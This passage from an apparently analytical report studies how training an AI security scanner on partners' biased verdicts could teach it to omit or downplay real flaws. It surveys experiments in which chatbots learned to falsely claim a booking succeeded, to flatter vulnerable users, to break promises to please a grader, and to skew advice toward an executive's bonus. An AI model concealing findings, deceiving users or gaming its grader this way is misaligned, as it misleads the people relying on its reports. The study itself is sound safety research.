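At w = 0.6 and v = 0, J is 0.4, so training still favors real findings over false alarms, consistent with the earlier analysis. With c = 1, a false alarm always scores −1, while a real finding the scanner is certain of averages 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. Silence scores 0, which is higher than both, so the scanner first learns to report real findings instead of false alarms and then learns not to report at all.

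J doesn't capture this because it compares only outputs that receive a verdict. A partner can wrongly dispute only the reports it sees, so its errors never change the reward of 0 for silence. The scanner gets that same 0 when it mistakenly stays silent about a real flaw.

A developer could penalise the scanner for not reporting flaws that the developer knows exist. In the example, a penalty larger than 0.2 would make reporting the better choice. But this works only for flaws that someone has confirmed without relying on the partner, and those are usually a small part of what a scanner is supposed to find.

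### Serious flaws disappear first

The calculations so far use the same probability of dispute for every real finding, but a self-interested partner would probably dispute serious flaws more often than trivial ones. Suppose a scanner that is always right reports 90 trivial flaws and 10 serious ones, and the partner disputes 10% of the trivial ones and 60% of the serious ones. The partner then confirms 81 trivial flaws and 4 serious ones, so the overall w is 15%. Using that average with c = 1 would give a threshold of 0.59, which seems tolerable.

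But the scanner can distinguish a password bypass from a misleading error message, so it learns from the two rates separately. The threshold for reporting trivial flaws is 0.56, while reporting serious flaws never increases the scanner's expected reward. Training removes all 10 serious findings and keeps the trivial ones. The share of reports that the partner confirms rises from 85% to 90%, so the scanner would appear to have improved.

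*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) concludes from training experiments that overall measures such as J don't predict the effects of systematic errors. It also points out that if a checker rejects every answer in some subject area, the model gets no useful signal there and can't improve. The problem is worse for a scanner because it can also stay silent, and a penalty for disputed reports pushes it to stop reporting that kind of flaw.

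Correcting for the average error rate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the developer knows that w is 0.15 overall and raises the reward for a confirmation just enough to compensate, from 1 to about 1.35. A serious finding that the scanner is certain of then earns an average of 0.4 × 1.35 − 0.6 × 1, or about −0.06, so silence is still better. Meanwhile, the threshold for reporting trivial flaws falls from 0.56 to 0.47, so the scanner reports more of the doubtful ones. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all tasks in their experiments and left rates that vary with the task or its difficulty to future work.

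The loss could also be hard to reverse. A model can learn from a confirmation only if it makes the report, so once a scanner stops reporting a kind of flaw, it can't learn from partners who have become honest about it. In Rad and colleagues' formula for perfectly accurate rewards, the speed of learning is proportional to [x(1 − x)]^1.5, where x is the share of attempts that are correct. Learning is therefore about 127 times slower when 1% of attempts are correct than when 50% are. If none are correct, this kind of training can't restore correct reporting.

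### Changing the penalty or the prize

One response is to stop punishing disputed reports. If c = 0 and w = 0.6, the scanner earns 0.4 on average for reporting a real flaw it is certain of, which is more than the 0 it gets for staying silent. But a report with only a 1% chance of being real also earns more than 0 on average (0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004), so the scanner learns to report any suspicion. Maintainers who already can't keep up with real flaws would get up to 99 false alarms with each one.

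*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses the reverse problem. A program that fails a test is almost certainly wrong, but one that passes may be wrong too, so the paper's method learns from the failures. When a partner often disputes real findings but rarely confirms false alarms, its confirmations are the trustworthy verdicts. However, learning only from confirmations amounts to setting c = 0.

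Lowering the penalty to c = 0.25 makes the threshold 0.2/(1 − w). For a partner with w = 0.6, this equals the developer's preferred 0.5. But for an honest partner it is 0.2, so the scanner would report findings with an estimated 80% chance of being false. No single penalty suits both partners if their verdicts train the same model and it can't distinguish their products.

The developer could instead keep the penalty and increase the reward for confirmations. To cancel the effect of wrongful disputes, the reward must be (1 + cw)/(1 − w). With c = 1 and w = 0.6, this is 4. A finding that is certain to be real then scores 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 on average, the penalty for a false alarm is still 1, and the threshold returns to 0.5. Natarajan and colleagues' second method, which weights the two kinds of mistake differently, uses the same ratio when c = 1.

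This works only if the developer has the right w. If it gives a reward of 4 for a confirmation but the partner disputes only 10% of real findings, the threshold drops to 0.22 and false alarms increase. Natarajan and colleagues suggest choosing the weight by testing it on held-out data, which doesn't require knowing the error rates. But held-out verdicts from the same partner would contain the same wrongful disputes, so the test would be reliable only if someone else had checked the findings.

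A correction that is harmless when the model must answer can also backfire when it can stay silent. Cai and colleagues have a second correction that needs only the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers, the equivalent of w. An invented reward scheme shows how w alone can be enough. Pay w for a confirmation and −(1 − w) for a dispute. A real finding then averages

(1 − w)w − w(1 − w) = 0,

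and a false alarm averages −J, whatever v is. The model learns to prefer real findings to false alarms. But if silence also earns 0, a certain finding only ties with silence, and a finding with any doubt attached does worse. A developer that borrows a method from mathematics training, where the model always has to give an answer, should check what the method does to silence.

### Why verdicts alone cannot reveal w

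All of these remedies require an estimate of w, which can't be worked out from a partner's verdicts alone. Suppose a partner confirms 45 of 100 findings and never confirms a false alarm. That could happen if 90 of the findings are real and the partner disputes half of them (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45), or if 50 are real and the partner disputes a tenth of them (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45).

The two explanations call for opposite responses. If 90 of the 100 findings are real, the scanner is excellent, and 45 of the partner's 55 disputes are wrong. If 50 are real, the scanner needs a lot of work, and only 5 of the disputes are wrong. A million more verdicts would only make the estimate of the 45% confirmation rate more precise. Changes over time are just as ambiguous, because a rise to 50% could mean a better scanner or a more honest partner.

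Mathematically, the share that the partner confirms is

q(1 − w) + (1 − q)v,

where q is the share of findings that are real. This is a single equation with three unknowns. Even after setting v to 0, two unknowns remain.

Natarajan and colleagues mention related work that replaces known error rates with an assumption about how the true classes are distributed. Roughly, the assumption has to guarantee that some recognisable kind of finding is always real. If every finding with a working demonstration of the attack is real, and the partner confirms 60% of those, then w is 0.4 for that group. The developer could apply the same rate to findings without a demonstration, but only if the partner disputes real findings of both kinds equally often. A self-interested partner probably doesn't, because denying a flaw is harder when anyone can run the attack. The estimate would then be too low for findings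 without a demonstration.

Testing the partner on cases with known answers avoids this guesswork. To estimate the error rates of an automated checker, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside about 1,500 mathematics problems and changed half of the correct answers to wrong ones. A developer could test a partner in the same way by planting flaws, but it would need enough of each kind that the partner might treat differently. To estimate a w of about 0.6 to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, it would need roughly 90 real flaws of that kind, which is a lot for serious flaws in one company's products.

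### Adding more reviewers

Another approach is to have several people judge the same findings. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates when the true answers are unknown. Its example is medical records, where doctors may record different answers for the same patient.

The method alternates between two steps until its estimates stop changing, as the data-labelling company Toloka describes in the documentation for its version. One step estimates how likely each possible answer is to be true, given everyone's responses and the current estimates of their error rates. The other re-estimates the error rates by comparing each person's responses with those probable answers. Responses from someone who often disagrees with otherwise reliable reviewers gradually count for less.

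A simplified case with two reviewers shows where the new information comes from. The partner confirms 45 of 100 findings, as before. An outside reviewer judges the same findings, misses 20% of the real ones at random, and, like the partner, never confirms a false alarm:

| What is true | Partner confirms | Outside reviewer confirms | Both confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 real, partner's w = 0.5 | 45 | 72 | 36 |
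| 50 real, partner's w = 0.1 | 45 | 40 | 36 |
| 90 real, partner's w = 0.5, shared bias | 45 | 36 | 36 |

In the first row, everything the outside reviewer confirmed is real, so the partner should have confirmed all 72 of those findings. It confirmed 36, which gives w = 0.5, and at that rate its 45 confirmations imply 90 real findings. In the second row, the partner confirmed 36 of the reviewer's 40, which gives w = 0.1 and 50 real findings. Without the outside reviewer, the partner's verdicts could not distinguish these two situations.

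If reviewers may also confirm false alarms, the developer needs three reviewers instead of two. Each reviewer then has two unknown error rates, which together with the unknown share of real findings makes seven unknowns. Three reviewers' verdicts on a finding can combine in eight ways. Because the shares of these combinations must add up to 1, they provide seven independent numbers, just enough to solve for the unknowns. The developer also has to assume that the reviewers are right more often than chance. Otherwise, a solution that swaps real and false findings would fit the data equally well.

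The calculation also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent once we know whether a finding is real. This assumption fails in the third row of the table. Of the 90 real flaws, 45 require an attacker inside the office, and both reviewers dispute these because they believe such flaws don't count. The partner confirms all 45 of the others, and the outside reviewer confirms 36 of those. Because the partner confirmed every flaw that the outside reviewer did, the method gives an estimate of only 45 real findings, none of them disputed by the partner, when the partner has actually disputed half of the 90. Adding more reviewers with the same belief would make the wrong answer look more certain. If one reviewer did confirm the internal flaws, the method could count that reviewer's correct verdicts as wrongful confirmations.

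Shared biases are likely where a developer could most easily get several verdicts. Engineers at the same company share an employer and often a threat model. Two vendors that build the same open-source component into their products can judge the same flaw, but both may gain by calling it unexploitable. Reviewers with no stake in the outcome can also make the same mistakes if some flaws are hard for everyone to recognise.

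Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Kohli's *Nine judges, two effective votes* (included in Gupta and Joshi's survey) found that nine leading AI judges made such similar mistakes that together they carried about as much information as two independent ones. An AI judge from the same developer as the scanner might also share the scanner's mistakes and so confirm its false alarms. Agreement among reviewers is good evidence about w only if they have different reasons to be wrong, and the verdicts alone can't establish whether they do.

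## Training experiments with faulty or interested feedback

According to the mathematics, a scanner trained on partners' verdicts will stop reporting any kind of real flaw that the partners reliably dispute. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by training language models on rewards they knew were wrong. Some used a checking program with planted errors, and others used simulated people who liked the wrong things. None of these experiments involved searching for software flaws.

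### Arithmetic with a faulty checker

Egashira and colleagues trained models to add and subtract long decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such answers perfectly, so the researchers knew each model's true accuracy regardless of the rewards it received. The two main models were OLMo3-7B and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. In each of 500 training steps, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 problems. With a perfect checker, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

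The researchers then planted one kind of error at a time in the checker:

| Planted error | Effect on the model's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers at random | slower learning, mostly with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting symbol | slower learning, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | a longer delay, then improvement |
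| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | accuracy falls almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The two errors had such different effects because the model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, while the model rewarded for "python" wrote some code and made up its output. For the problem above, the "python" model answered −33.054 instead of the correct 79.637.

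Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases. Rewarding a phrase that was common in the model's early answers led to collapse if the phrase tended to appear in wrong answers. If it tended to appear in right ones, accuracy usually stopped improving but did not collapse. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers died out and did little harm.

Wrongful confirmations could affect a scanner in the same way. Suppose partners confirm every report of an outdated component without checking whether the product runs the affected code. Such reports are easy to write, so the scanner would learn to produce many of them, and it would get worse at finding real flaws if they replaced careful analysis.

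In one test, removing some of the checker's errors made the results worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers stopped accepting near misses on one side of the right answer, which halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted. Results probably got worse because the model learned to aim too high or too low. By analogy, partners who accept understated severity but reject overstated severity might distort a scanner more than partners who carelessly accept both kinds of error.

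### When avoidance does harm

The models learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected, even when the answer was correct. Suppose a model writes four answers to one problem: two are wrong, one is correct but contains the forbidden symbol, and one is correct without it. Only the last earns a reward of 1, so training makes it more probable and the other three less probable, including the correct one with the symbol. After many problems, the model stops using the symbol but still does the arithmetic.

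At first, the checker that rejected English answers rejected almost everything. Qwen avoided rejection by answering in Chinese, and OLMo by adding repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. Both models then got better at arithmetic.

This was harmless because an answer's language doesn't affect whether it is correct. A scanner whose partners disliked a certain style of report could likewise change its style without making its findings less accurate. But if partners dispute password bypasses because the repairs are expensive, the scanner can avoid the penalty only by not reporting the flaw or by describing it so mildly that the partner no longer objects.

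In both cases, the partner's measured rate of wrongful disputes would fall as the scanner stopped submitting the reports that the partner wrongly disputed. A developer could mistake this for the partner becoming more honest. The developer would have to check how many known flaws the scanner still reports to notice the harmful case.

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on some steps. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten turned early plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the rewarded phrase alongside correct arithmetic. These tests concerned wrongly accepted answers, so they don't show how much checking would make a scanner again report a finding it had learned to leave out.

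### How much error training tolerates

Gupta and Joshi's survey finds the same pattern more widely. The damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can learn to exploit the errors. In one study, a Qwen model improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when all rewards were correct. But a Llama model's performance collapsed when they reversed 30%, and in another study, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3 to 5 percentage points.

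Some studies examined accidental wrongful rejections. An audit of 226,000 answers rejected by mathematics checkers found that 38.5% were correct, and that these were most often rejected because of language, formatting or notation. Models trained with these mistakes scored 51.8%, compared with 54.5% after the researchers corrected the mistakes. Training can therefore work reasonably well even when more than a third of rejections are wrong, at least if the model can express the same correct answer in another way.

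Errors are more worrying when they cluster on difficult cases. One AI checker that worked without an answer key rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Security engineers might similarly reject correct reports of subtle attacks more often than reports of obvious ones, even without a motive. Training an AI on their verdicts could then discourage it from reporting the attacks that people most need help finding.

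A stable average can hide such losses. In one study of models trained on their own majority votes, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. The average could rise because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most used mathematics. One Qwen model gained 21.4 percentage points on a mathematics test after training on random rewards. It could complete more than half of the test's problems when given the first 60% of each, which suggests that it had seen the test before. The survey found no training study of faulty checkers for long tasks in which a model uses tools, as a vulnerability scanner does.

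### Rewards from simulated users

Unlike arithmetic checkers, users often react emotionally to bad news. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In the scenario closest to a wrongful dispute, a chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot truthfully reported the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the trip.

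Another scenario involved users who wanted approval for harmful plans, such as returning to drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such approval, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the background information didn't describe those users as gullible.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking scenario, though, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began to nudge users away from making one, which was harder for the AI judges to recognise. Standard tests for flattery and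 toxic language often failed to detect the changes. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot's scores matched those of the original model.

The experiment shows that models can learn such behaviour, but not how often real users would teach it, because the researchers wrote the weakness into the simulated users' instructions. The main model had only 8 billion parameters, but larger models of up to 27 billion also became more harmful. Real users do sometimes reward bad behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a chat log in which a user praised answers that broke the chatbot's safety rules.

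Later work found similar but mostly smaller effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts preferred by simulated audiences. Harmful or misleading content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The increases look large in relative terms because the starting rates were low. After training, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's social media posts but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% of the other's. Misrepresentation in the second model's sales pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

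*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a public chatbot whose developers built a model to predict whether a user would give an answer a thumbs-up, but found it unsuitable as a direct reward. The share of positive ratings varied with the type of request, so the model could predict ratings well by recognising the type instead of judging the answer. A model that predicts partners' verdicts could similarly give every reported password bypass a low score, regardless of the evidence. The developers still used their model's predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

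A developer can also screen out unclear feedback. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that learns from users' reactions only when they give a clear verdict on the result, which excludes sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort. This screening wouldn't catch a wrongful dispute, since "not real" is a clear verdict.

A large pool of users does not necessarily dilute bad feedback either. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user's ratings could change a model's output for all users, such as by making the code it wrote less secure.

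### Models that side with their grader

A model trained on biased rewards might learn a narrow habit, such as not reporting one type of flaw. It might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader (whatever scores its output) rewards and producing that.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the general strategy in intermediate versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The versions came from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers further trained copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. For another, they swapped the two preferences.

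Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it couldn't complete its programming task without that tool. This is how often the copies broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The researchers found a similar trend in harmless matters of coding style, where they also set the grader's preferences against users'. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader, while the balance they struck between users' preferences and those of OpenAI's leadership changed comparatively little. In an example from OpenAI's post on the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a late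 version for a random odd number, but a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

When an AI is trained on verdicts, the partner is effectively the grader. A scanner with this general strategy could adapt to a company whose verdicts it had never trained on. For example, it might read that a release is due on Friday, infer that serious findings are unwelcome and leave them out. The o3 results make this plausible, but they come from a single training run, and the increase was small or uncertain on some tests.

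The study did not train models on biased verdicts either, but it tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with tests they could cheat. The researchers reversed the preferences of the grader and its rivals, then measured the average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style. After the training that taught the models to cheat, this shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. Faulty rewards can apparently strengthen a model's general strategy of following the grader's preferences, though the size of the effect varies widely.

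### Advice that favours the boss

A scanner may favour a partner's interests even before it is trained on verdicts. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested this with eight models in 5,757 trials. Each model advised a fictional company on whether to cut a research programme, a marketing campaign or an equipment purchase. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the company was just above that target, and in others it was $30,000 short. Cutting research or marketing would close the gap, but cancelling the equipment purchase would not affect operating income.

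The researchers told each model to be objective and said that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. When the company was short of the target, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cuts to research and marketing that were larger by 8.1 percentage points of the budget. The increase was 3.5 points for models reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor. Recommendations on the equipment did not shift in this way.

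Some of the extra cutting may have been a reasonable response to a shortfall, so the effect of reporting to the chief executive is the difference between the groups, which was 3.8 points compared with the auditor group. If the reporting line had no effect, a difference at least that large in that direction would appear by chance about 6.5% of the time. A follow-up with four models gives stronger evidence, since the shortfall raised the recommended cuts by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor but by only 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

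Five of the eight models recommended significantly larger cuts when their chief executive's bonus was at stake. Several of the eight, including o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were well behind the best models available in April 2026, when the main trials ran, so newer models may behave differently.

Telling models explicitly that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence them reduced their response to it from 9.7 points to 1.9. Asking them to consider all stakeholders barely reduced it. A developer could run a similar test by giving a scanner the same code and changing only whether the scanner reports to a product manager with a release bonus or to an outside auditor. Any difference in its findings would be a bias that training on verdicts might strengthen.

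### What a scanner would probably learn

The evidence best supports the prediction that a scanner would stop reporting the types of flaw that its partners dispute. Models in the arithmetic experiments avoided correct answers that the checker rejected, and the booking chatbot stopped mentioning true errors that users disliked. A scanner can also learn to recognise what developers will reject. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) trained small models to predict developers' reactions to CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer. The best one predicted rejections with 68% precision and 87% recall. That may be a modest result, because a program that always predicted rejection would get the same combined score for precision and recall if developers rejected about 61% of the comments. It is unknown how far a scanner's silence would extend beyond the disputed flaws.

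Such feedback could also teach Claude to understate severity. If partners confirm a password bypass rated "low" but dispute the same one rated "critical", the lower rating gets a higher reward, just as an answer in Chinese did over one in English. No experiment has tested this with security findings. Lower ratings could also be more accurate, since Claude has often overrated flaws, so the developer would need ratings from someone with no stake in the product to tell the difference.

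A scanner might also learn to tailor its reports to particular customers, though this is more speculative. The chatbot that singled out 2% of users shows that a model can learn to do this when its context reveals whom it is dealing with, and a scanner reads a company's code and often its threat model. But that chatbot learned from thousands of simulated conversations, while a partner may judge only a few dozen serious findings. If a scanner did tailor its reports, honest partners would still get full ones, and tests on public code might not reveal the problem.

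The evidence is weakest for the claim that wrongful disputes make a model generally dishonest. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, harmful habits often spread to other scenarios, and late versions of o3 broke promises when they believed the grader wanted finished work. But a scanner could learn that partners don't count attackers inside the office as a threat without learning to deceive anyone. Wrongful disputes probably teach a habit of concealment if the model still detects the flaw it leaves out, and a mistaken standard if it doesn't, but nobody has measured this.

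### The missing experiment

CodeReviewBench's training run appears to be the closest published test of these predictions, but the developers whose actions it used had no known interest in rejecting true findings.

A direct test would need code with known flaws and a working attack for each, so that the researchers could judge the scanner without relying on a partner. They could assign the code to simulated partners with recognisably different products, then train copies of one scanner on different verdicts. If one real flaw in ten is serious, the second and third copies below face the same overall wrongful-dispute rate of 15%:

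| Verdicts used in training | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| All correct | how well the scanner learns from honest, accurate partners |
| 15% of real findings disputed at random | the cost of ordinary mistakes |
| 60% of serious findings and 10% of trivial ones disputed | whether the pattern matters when the overall rate stays the same |
| The same pattern, but only from a few partners | whether the scanner treats those partners differently |
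| The same pattern, but partners confirm serious flaws if the scanner rates them minor | whether the scanner learns to understate severity |

The scanner must be free to stay silent and to choose its own severity ratings. The researchers should vary the penalty for a disputed report. According to the silence threshold, the third copy should stop reporting serious flaws if the penalty for a dispute equals the reward for a confirmation, but should keep reporting the ones it is certain of if the penalty is only a third of the reward. If those reports disappeared even at the lower penalty, the simple model would be missing something important.

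After training, the researchers would give every copy new code and count how many known flaws of each type it reported. If the code contained about 80 serious flaws, they would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the reporting rate from 80% to 60%. They would need several training runs for each kind of verdict, since one run can turn out unusually well or badly.

They could also ask each copy directly about flaws it had left out of its report. If a copy correctly identifies a flaw when asked, it can still find the flaw but has learned to withhold it. Giving it the same code under different partners' names would test whether it tailors its reports to the partner, and tasks like the broken promise would test whether dishonesty had spread beyond security. Further training on correct verdicts would show whether the missing findings return.

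Simulated partners can only follow rules the researchers write, so a second stage would need people with a real stake. Developers could judge a scanner's findings in practice products they had built, and half of them, chosen at random, could get a bonus for releasing on time. The difference between the two groups' verdicts would measure the effect of the bonus, and training a separate scanner on each group's verdicts would show how much of that effect carries over to the model.

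## Mechanisms that reward honest verdicts

If a release bonus leads engineers to dispute true findings, an AI developer could try to change what partners gain from their verdicts instead of correcting the data afterwards. Economists call the study of rules that shape such incentives mechanism design. They call a rule *strategyproof* if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Some proposed rules only change how the developer combines the verdicts, while others involve paying or charging the people who give them.

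Whether a rule works depends on what the participants want. A partner that disputes a true finding may want the next scanner to report fewer flaws of that kind, or may only want to close the finding without a repair. A developer can weaken the first motive by limiting how much one verdict influences the next model, but the partner still saves money by closing the finding. The router firm would save money by marking the password bypass "not real" even if the scanner's developer discarded every verdict.

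### How one labeller can distort a shared model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers labellers who want different things from the model their judgements train. Each labeller compares pairs of outputs and says which is better. The developer uses these comparisons to estimate how much each labeller values various features of the output, then trains the model to maximise the labellers' average satisfaction. A labeller can misreport their preferences to move the model closer to what they want.

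One of their examples has two labellers and two possible models. Suppose the labellers are partners and the features are how brief a scanner's reports are and how well it covers attackers inside the office:

| | Brevity | Coverage of inside attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scanner B | 0.75 | 0 |

One partner values only brevity and the other values only coverage. If both are honest, scanner A gives them a total of 1 and scanner B gives them 0.75, so the developer chooses A. But the partner that values brevity can pretend to dislike coverage as much as it likes brevity. Scanner A then appears to be worth 0 to that partner, so A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the developer chooses B. The dishonest partner's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other partner gets nothing.

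Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one existing training method, a single dishonest labeller can make the result almost worthless to the group. In their example, the labeller claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values, and the method lets that labeller claim a preference as strong as those of all the others combined. This example is a worst case, so it doesn't show how much harm a typical dishonest labeller would do.

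Making the method strategyproof can reduce the satisfaction it achieves. With k labellers, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the satisfaction that the best model would provide. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. By this theorem, if a voting rule can elect any of at least three candidates and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule always elects one particular voter's favourite.

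Kleine Buening and colleagues treat each possible model as a candidate and each labeller as a voter. A strategyproof training method must then either follow a single labeller or always choose between the same two models. Suppose it follows one of ten labellers, who slightly prefers model A to model B, while the other nine want B and get almost nothing from A. The method chooses A, which gives a total satisfaction of about 1, when B would have given almost 10. If the method always chooses between the same two models, all ten labellers may want a third. Following a labeller chosen at random doesn't help in the worst case, because each labeller may have a different favourite while all share the same second choice.

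### Replacing the average with a median

To get around this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and use the median instead of the mean. Suppose five partners say how much weight the next scanner should give a type of flaw, and their answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The mean is 4.6 and the median is 4. If the partner that answered 9 changes its answer to 20, the mean rises to 6.8 but the median stays at 4. That partner can change the median only by answering less than 4, which would move the median further from the weight the partner wants.

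Their method, the pessimistic median, estimates how much each labeller values each feature, with a margin of error, and takes the median across labellers for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best if the true medians are as unfavourable as the margins allow. The method is only approximately strategyproof, because an estimation error can make the group seem to dislike a feature that it likes, which leaves some incentive to lie. The most a labeller can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each labeller, so collecting four times as many comparisons from each labeller halves this limit.

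The guarantee requires each labeller's comparisons to cover the whole range of models that lying could produce, not just those similar to the best one. The developer must also be able to adjust each feature of the model without affecting the others. The two scanners above violate this assumption, because the developer could make reports shorter only by reducing coverage. Real scanners probably violate it too, since people have limited time to read reports.

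If the features are independent and the estimates are exact, the chosen model maximizes every feature with a positive median and minimizes every feature with a negative one, so the rule amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. This protects the model against a few partners that exaggerate, but not if most partners have the same interest in disputing. For example, if three of the five would prefer not to get reports of attackers inside the office, the next scanner won't report them.

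None of the three has to lie to get this result. Kleine Buening and colleagues want the model to satisfy the labellers' combined preferences, so by their standard the outcome is a success. But whether a flaw is real doesn't depend on how many partners want to hear about it. The median can still be wrong when partners are asked for facts. If all five know that a flaw is almost certainly real, but three of them report a probability of 10%, the median is 10%.

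### Giving accurate labellers more weight

A developer can also check partners' past answers against later events. In the method of Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, labellers estimate the probability that one output is better than another. The developer deploys the model and learns from customers' experience which output was actually better. It then multiplies each labeller's weight by

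1 − α × (average squared error),

where α sets how harshly the method treats mistakes. A labeller who says 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the first output turns out to be better and 0.64 if it turns out to be worse.

Scoring labellers by squared error rewards honesty. Suppose a labeller believes the first output has an 80% chance of being better. Reporting 0.8 gives an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 1 raises it to 0.20, and reporting 0.2 raises it to 0.52. Economists call a scoring rule *proper* if people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

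The weights can change quickly. Suppose α is 0.5, one labeller always says 0.8, another always says 0.2, and the first output always turns out to be better. After ten rounds, the first labeller's weight has fallen from 1 to 0.82 and the second's to 0.02, so the second has about 2.5% of the total influence. Hao and Duan prove that with a suitable α, the combined forecast becomes about as accurate as the best labeller's, and its average shortfall over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. They tested the method only on simulated labellers with randomly generated preferences.

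Hao and Duan also conclude that the median is not truthful. They differ from Kleine Buening and colleagues because the two papers assume different motives. Kleine Buening's labellers care about how the model behaves, while Hao and Duan's want as much influence as possible. Under a median rule, only the middle answer has influence, so labellers who want influence give the answer they expect to be in the middle. A developer therefore needs to know what its partners want to tell whether a rule is strategyproof for them.

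Unlike the median, reweighting protects the model even if most partners are dishonest. It also works on partners that don't care about their influence, because even if they keep lying, their verdicts will have little effect on the next scanner.

The outcomes are hard to obtain. Customers soon notice whether a summary is useful, but a real vulnerability may go unattacked for years, so the absence of an attack is weak evidence that a finding was wrong. If the developer instead learns the outcomes from the partners whose verdicts it is checking, the method is circular.

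A single weight for each partner can also hide selective lying. Suppose a partner answers 0 or 1 on 50 findings in each round and lies only about the five most serious ones. Its average squared error is 0.1, the same as an honest partner's with five careless mistakes. With α at 0.5, the lying partner still has 60% of its original weight after ten rounds. A developer would need separate weights for different types of flaw, and might have few verdicts from any one partner on serious flaws.

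### Charging partners for their influence

Another way to discourage exaggeration is to charge each participant for the loss that its answer causes the others. Economists call these charges Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments. Suppose a developer is deciding whether its next scanner should report flaws that only an attacker inside the office could exploit. One partner would pay $5,000 to leave these flaws out, while two others value including them at $3,000 and $4,000. The developer includes them because the $7,000 total is more than $5,000.

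The partner that values including the flaws at $4,000 pays $2,000. Without its answer, the developer would have left the flaws out, and the other two partners together would have been $2,000 better off ($5,000 − $3,000). By the same reasoning, the partner that values including them at $3,000 pays $1,000. The partner that wants to leave them out pays nothing, because its answer didn't change the decision.

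If that partner claimed that leaving them out was worth $8,000, it would get its way. But it would have to pay $7,000, the amount the others lost, for something worth only $5,000 to it, so it does better by telling the truth.

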